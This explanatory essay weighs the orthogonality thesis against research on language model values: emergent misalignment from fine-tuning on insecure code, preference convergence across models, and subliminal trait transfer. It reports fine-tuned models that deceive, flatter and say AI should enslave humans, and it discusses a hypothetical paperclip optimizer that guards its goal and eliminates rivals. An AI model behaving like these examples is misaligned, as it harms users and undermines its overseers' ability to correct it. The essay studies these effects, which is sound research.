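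The argument is that keeping a simple goal puts an optimizer at a disadvantage. A paperclip-maker that keeps improving itself has to preserve the idea of a paperclip through every change in its understanding of physics. It also has to keep paperclips as its final goal after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Meanwhile, its rivals can put all their effort into becoming more capable. The post also cites human history, in which an evolved urge to explore the next valley has grown into a wish to map the universe, as a sign that goals become more general as intelligence grows.

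A paperclip-maker can value intelligence as a means, so it can put off making paperclips, invest everything in research and compete on nearly equal terms. The post accepts that this is possible but expects the burden of translating the goal to matter over a long contest. If the burden reduced the paperclip-maker's resources relative to its rival's by 0.1 per cent each period, then from an equal start it would have about 37 per cent as much as the rival after 1,000 periods. But if it started with ten times as much, the rival would need about 2,300 periods to catch up, and the paperclip-maker might eliminate it before then.

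The strongest objection, as the post recognises, is that an agent with a narrow goal might need to win only once, after which it would have no competitors. The post replies that a sole ruler would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it can't foresee, all of which reward greater intelligence. That is true, but the ruler could pursue intelligence only as a means of making paperclips, so the reply doesn't show that it would stop wanting them.

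It is also unclear whether "more intelligence" is a goal that an agent could more easily keep when its model of the world changes. There are many ways to be more intelligent, and an agent that pursued intelligence for its own sake would have to decide which of them counted. Selection doesn't always favour intelligence either, as Powell pointed out. Ants, for example, are very successful without much of it.

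The post concedes that these agents are possible, so it disagrees with Bostrom less than it first appears to, and evidence could help settle what remains. The post lists several results that would count against its view. For example, increasingly capable models might keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they represent the world, or systems that can modify themselves might protect whatever goals they started with.

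## Language models: similar abilities, and values that can be shared or changed

A programmer can give an idealised planner a new goal without changing its knowledge or its search. A language model has no separate component for goals, but developers train it in two stages that affect its abilities and behaviour differently. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, most of it written by people. This gives it most of its knowledge and the ability to write like a nurse, a lawyer or a swindler. Later training shapes how it normally behaves. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes three common steps in this later training: the model imitates good answers to instructions, learns from ranked answers, and receives reward for correct results. The last step can also improve reasoning, so later training doesn't affect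 behaviour alone. But if most abilities are in place before it begins, a developer might be able to change how a model uses them while leaving the abilities almost intact.

Researchers who study language models' values usually treat them as tendencies to choose or recommend some outcomes over others. These tendencies may or may not reflect final goals.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

The best-known evidence that values can change in this way comes from an experiment first published in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) review it and add new results in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 requests for programming help, each with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code for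 new requests more than 80 per cent of the time.

It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Another model graded its answers to eight selected questions for harm and rated 20 per cent of them misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment. In the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent.

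Three comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. Models trained on the same insecure code did not show the effect either when the users in the training examples had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The code itself therefore can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the apparent intention behind an answer. An assistant that slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably malicious, and a model that learns to write like that assistant may take on its other traits.

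Later work on the networks' internal activity fits this explanation. One group found that training on insecure code strengthened a feature associated with toxic characters, and that this feature then became active on unrelated questions. The effect also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained, so it does not depend on the later training that makes models helpful and harmless.

### Whether the abilities survive

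A model that gives terrible advice might have become worse at everything. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) by fine-tuning eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. They measured ability separately, with science questions, mathematics problems and instruction-following tests.

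If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure of the shift is

(r′ − r)/(1 − r)

A model that deceives in 50 per cent of cases before and 70 per cent afterwards has a shift of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Shift towards misalignment | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
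|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original ability scores, and three of those six shifted by about 0.2 while scoring slightly better than before. Twelve of the datasets had a harmless version with the same questions but good answers, and training on these versions caused almost no misalignment. Ministral lost both ability and alignment, so incompetence may explain part of its shift. The last column is a reason for caution about the other models too, because many gave more muddled answers after fine-tuning. The ability tests largely missed this,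 and the researchers scored behaviour only on the answers that still made sense.

The results for Qwen3.8-27B may be weak evidence about its values. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original network unchanged. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and in 48 of its 64 layers the added numbers did not reach the main mechanism for combining information across words.

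These experiments support the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, since models with nearly the same abilities behaved quite differently. The support is limited because, as Betley and colleagues stress, the harmful behaviour was scattered and not directed at any goal. A model that praises Nazis and recommends hitmen need not have a plan, let alone a final goal as specific as making paperclips.

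### Values that move together

Training GPT-4o on bad code also gave it the attitude that humans should be enslaved, although nobody trained it for that directly. Developers therefore cannot set a real model's values one at a time. The values do not all shift by the same amount, however. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the two models' shifts differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. Two models can thus have the same bad score when one has become deceptive and the other bigoted.

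Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn a narrow bad habit without becoming misaligned more broadly. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved copies of their models every five steps during training on insecure code. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last copy saved before it appeared had already learned, on average, 93 per cent of the coding habit. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping training early usually avoids misalignment. Betley and colleagues had concluded the opposite from a model whose coding habit kept strengthening after misalignment began. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules on one narrow task and found none that gave clearly better behaviour elsewhere while teaching the task equally well. The three results are compatible if a model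 can learn most of a bad habit, but not all of it, without becoming misaligned more broadly.

The 20 per cent figure also depends on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original researchers picked the eight questions after seeing interesting answers to them, and that the rate was only 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only two of 12 open models, both very large. Domingues and colleagues, who used other datasets and measures, found no clear relation between the effect and model size. Training their eight open models on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the original questions, though it did increase discrimination. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect, and how easily further training reverses it, can depend on details as minor as the length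 of the training answers.

These findings are consistent with the claim that a great many combinations of ability and values are possible, but they are evidence that developers can't build every combination equally easily with present methods. For example, to get a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise kind, they may have to give it an innocent reason for writing the code.

### Do more capable models prefer the same things?

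Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that the preferences of models from different companies grew more alike as the models became more capable, even though later training could have pushed them apart. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing each pair from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because a model's answers can vary.

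They then gave each outcome a score that varied at random around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84 per cent of the time. When one set of scores predicts nearly all of a model's choices, the choices are coherent. The larger models fitted better. They also went round in circles less often, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x in under 1 per cent of the triples tested. Asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the most capable models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

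Coherence does not imply agreement, since two models could each have a perfectly consistent ranking and one could be the reverse of the other. The finding about agreement, rather than the one about coherence, bears on whether intelligence and goals are correlated in the minds that come to exist, and among these models they were correlated.

Some of the trend may come from the measurement, much as chance inflated the measured similarity of large models' internal representations. When a model answers inconsistently, its scores are noisy, and noise lowers the measured correlation between models. If two models' preferences have a true correlation of 0.8, but noise accounts for half the variation in each model's scores, the measured correlation will be 0.4. As the models become more consistent, it will rise towards 0.8 even if their underlying preferences don't change.

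### Choices on paper

A forced choice between two sentences is also a doubtful measure of a value. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave similar choices to five newer and older models while they were supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Broad priorities remained stable, but the rankings within categories changed, and the exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A change of that size would move the GPT-4o estimate from ten American lives to four or 25.

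Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its ranking of countries most with context, and the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, changed its ranking least. This fits poorly with the view that more capable models have more settled values, although five models are too few to establish a trend. All five favoured poorer countries more in video scripts than in the plain question. The models may share habits that vary with the type of request, in which case a test using only one type would make one of those habits look like a fixed ranking. Language matters too, as translating 18 dilemmas into English reversed between two and six of each model's choices in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026).

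A stronger test of a value is whether the model acts on it. The evidence reviewed in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) is mixed. Models often endorse a position but act inconsistently with it. In one of these studies, a model's measured preferences predicted which charities it recommended and which requests it refused, but had little or no consistent effect on how well it did a task. People usually try harder when they care about the result. If a model doesn't, its choices may show what it would say about an outcome without showing whether it would work for it.

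Newer comparisons between developers suggest that models may share broad ideals but, like people, settle conflicts between them differently. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), most leading models came closest to the same human profile, one that fits only 10.5 per cent of respondents to the World Values Survey. But *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred values from clinical decisions, where good aims conflict, and found no evidence that leading models were less varied than a panel of physicians. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compared how one model from each of six developers responded when a user pressed it to go against its training. The models differed in how far they gave way and in how they resisted, for example by refusing outright or by offering an alternative.

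### Rivers of time

Models also resemble each other when a request has no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. The average similarity between pairs of different models was between 0.71 and 0.82, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

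Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two metaphors about time will score as similar just because both are metaphors about time. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request passed the 0.8 mark that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains.

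In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of the answers about time compared it to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The original study had no human answers for comparison either, and many people would probably say "river" too.

This similarity has little direct bearing on any version of the orthogonality thesis, because a model can favour a metaphor without having goals. It is more useful as a clue to where shared tendencies come from. Fortier and colleagues measured similarity after each stage of post-training in two families of models and found it was already high after the first. They then used about a thousand examples to teach a pretrained-only model to follow instructions. Thirty of the examples were metaphors, but none were about time or the other four topics in the test. The model still favoured one comparison for most topics.

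Adding one example with the model's existing favourite made that favourite appear in 48 to 92 per cent of answers, depending on the topic. A single example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model kept writing about rivers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that later training can amplify these tendencies but not introduce them, which is a little too strong because the model did adopt the sandwich comparison after five to seven copies of the example. New tendencies evidently need more examples than existing ones, and Betley used far more, with 6,000 pieces of code.

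### Preferences that pass through numbers

Models could also resemble each other because some learn from the outputs of others. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs seem unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the method described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, then train a student model on the rest. After training, the student answers "cat" more often when asked for its favourite animal.

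Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed through numbers mainly when teacher and student had the same base model. A simplified version of their explanation applies to a student that starts from the same internal numbers as the teacher had before it acquired the trait. Let d be the small change that gave the teacher the trait, and let J describe how small changes to the internal numbers affect the outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly Jd. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

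d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the outputs are about. With a different starting point, the same outputs may call for quite different internal changes, and this guarantee disappears.

The effect can therefore be used to test independence, although later results have made the test less clear-cut. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights, the order of the training text, the text itself and the design of the model. They counted how many students were more likely to name the animal than every comparison student trained on neutral numbers.

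| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student (%) | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different order of text | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting numbers | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting numbers and text | 37 | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

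Shared origins made the transfer much stronger but were not necessary. Results with larger models vary. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student named cats in a few per cent of answers after training on a Qwen model's numbers, while a Qwen student did so in 57 to 80 per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. Nief and colleagues consider the whole effect fragile. In their experiments it usually vanished when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training, and when they trained the full network instead of using LoRA. Tang and colleagues found the effect with full training, but in a very small model.

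A failed transfer does not prove that two models are independent, because some models pass on preferences easily but acquire few from others. Tang and colleagues' smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. A successful transfer does not prove a common origin either, because pairs with the same origin had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from lists of numbers it had generated.

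Ordinary prose is a more likely source of the agreement between rival companies' models than the numbers, which probably explain little of it. Other researchers have passed preferences between different model families through text, even after filtering out the obvious references. Larger datasets can also carry traits between families. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher whose instructions identified it as GPT. A Gemma student trained on 100,000 of the teacher's outputs, with every such name removed, ranked GPT as its own most likely identity.

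### Shared text, shared methods, shared outputs or greater ability

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining text is a main reason why capable models have similar preferences. Fortier's metaphors support a similar explanation for similar answers, though favoring river metaphors is very different from having a view about whose life matters more. It is not obvious that text alone would produce a set of values that is uncommon among people. Developers who all reward helpful, inoffensive answers could produce it, but the text could also contribute, because the people who write most of the internet are not typical of humanity. Learning from other models' outputs could spread any of these tendencies further, and Jiang and colleagues mention it as a possible cause of the similarity they found.

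The remaining explanation is that greater ability itself leads minds towards the same values. Of the four explanations, only this one would count against the claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in minds generally, not just in models built the way people build them now. The correlation in *Utility Engineering* can't establish it, because the more capable models also tend to have seen more of the same text and had more careful later training. Emergent misalignment is evidence against a strong form of it. If ability kept a model's values fixed, training on a few thousand examples should not change them while leaving its test scores nearly the same.

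An experiment could separate the four by training models from scratch and varying one factor at a time, as Tang and colleagues did for subliminal learning. Researchers would use two collections of text that teach the same facts and skills but come from societies with different values, such as one that admires thrift and one that admires display. Later training would follow one of two sets of rules, one that puts honesty before kindness when they conflict and one that does the reverse. Some models would also learn from the outputs of a single earlier model, while others would see no model's outputs. Researchers would train each kind of model at a low and a high level of ability. That makes 16 combinations, or 48 models with three runs of each, all with different starting weights.

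Experiments to distinguish these explanations would measure preferences in several contexts and languages, correct for noise, and include tasks where a model has to give something up to get the outcome it supposedly prefers. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

| Main cause | Which models should agree more than the rest |
|---|---|
| Shared human text | Those trained on the same collection |
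| Similar training by developers | Those trained under the same rules |
| Learning from other models | Those that saw the earlier model's outputs |
| Greater ability | The more able ones, even when they share none of the above |

Capability and shared training text could also act together. More capable models might agree more only when they were trained on the same text, because they had learned it better. This would fit the existing results without being evidence that intelligence leads to particular values.

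The experiment would be expensive. Trhlik and colleagues left out models with fewer than about eight billion parameters because smaller ones tend not to have coherent preferences, so all 48 models might have to be at least that large. The two collections would also have to differ on the values that matter most. Nearly all human writing treats pain as bad, so if every model did too, the researchers could not tell whether that view came from the models' own reasoning or from their training text.
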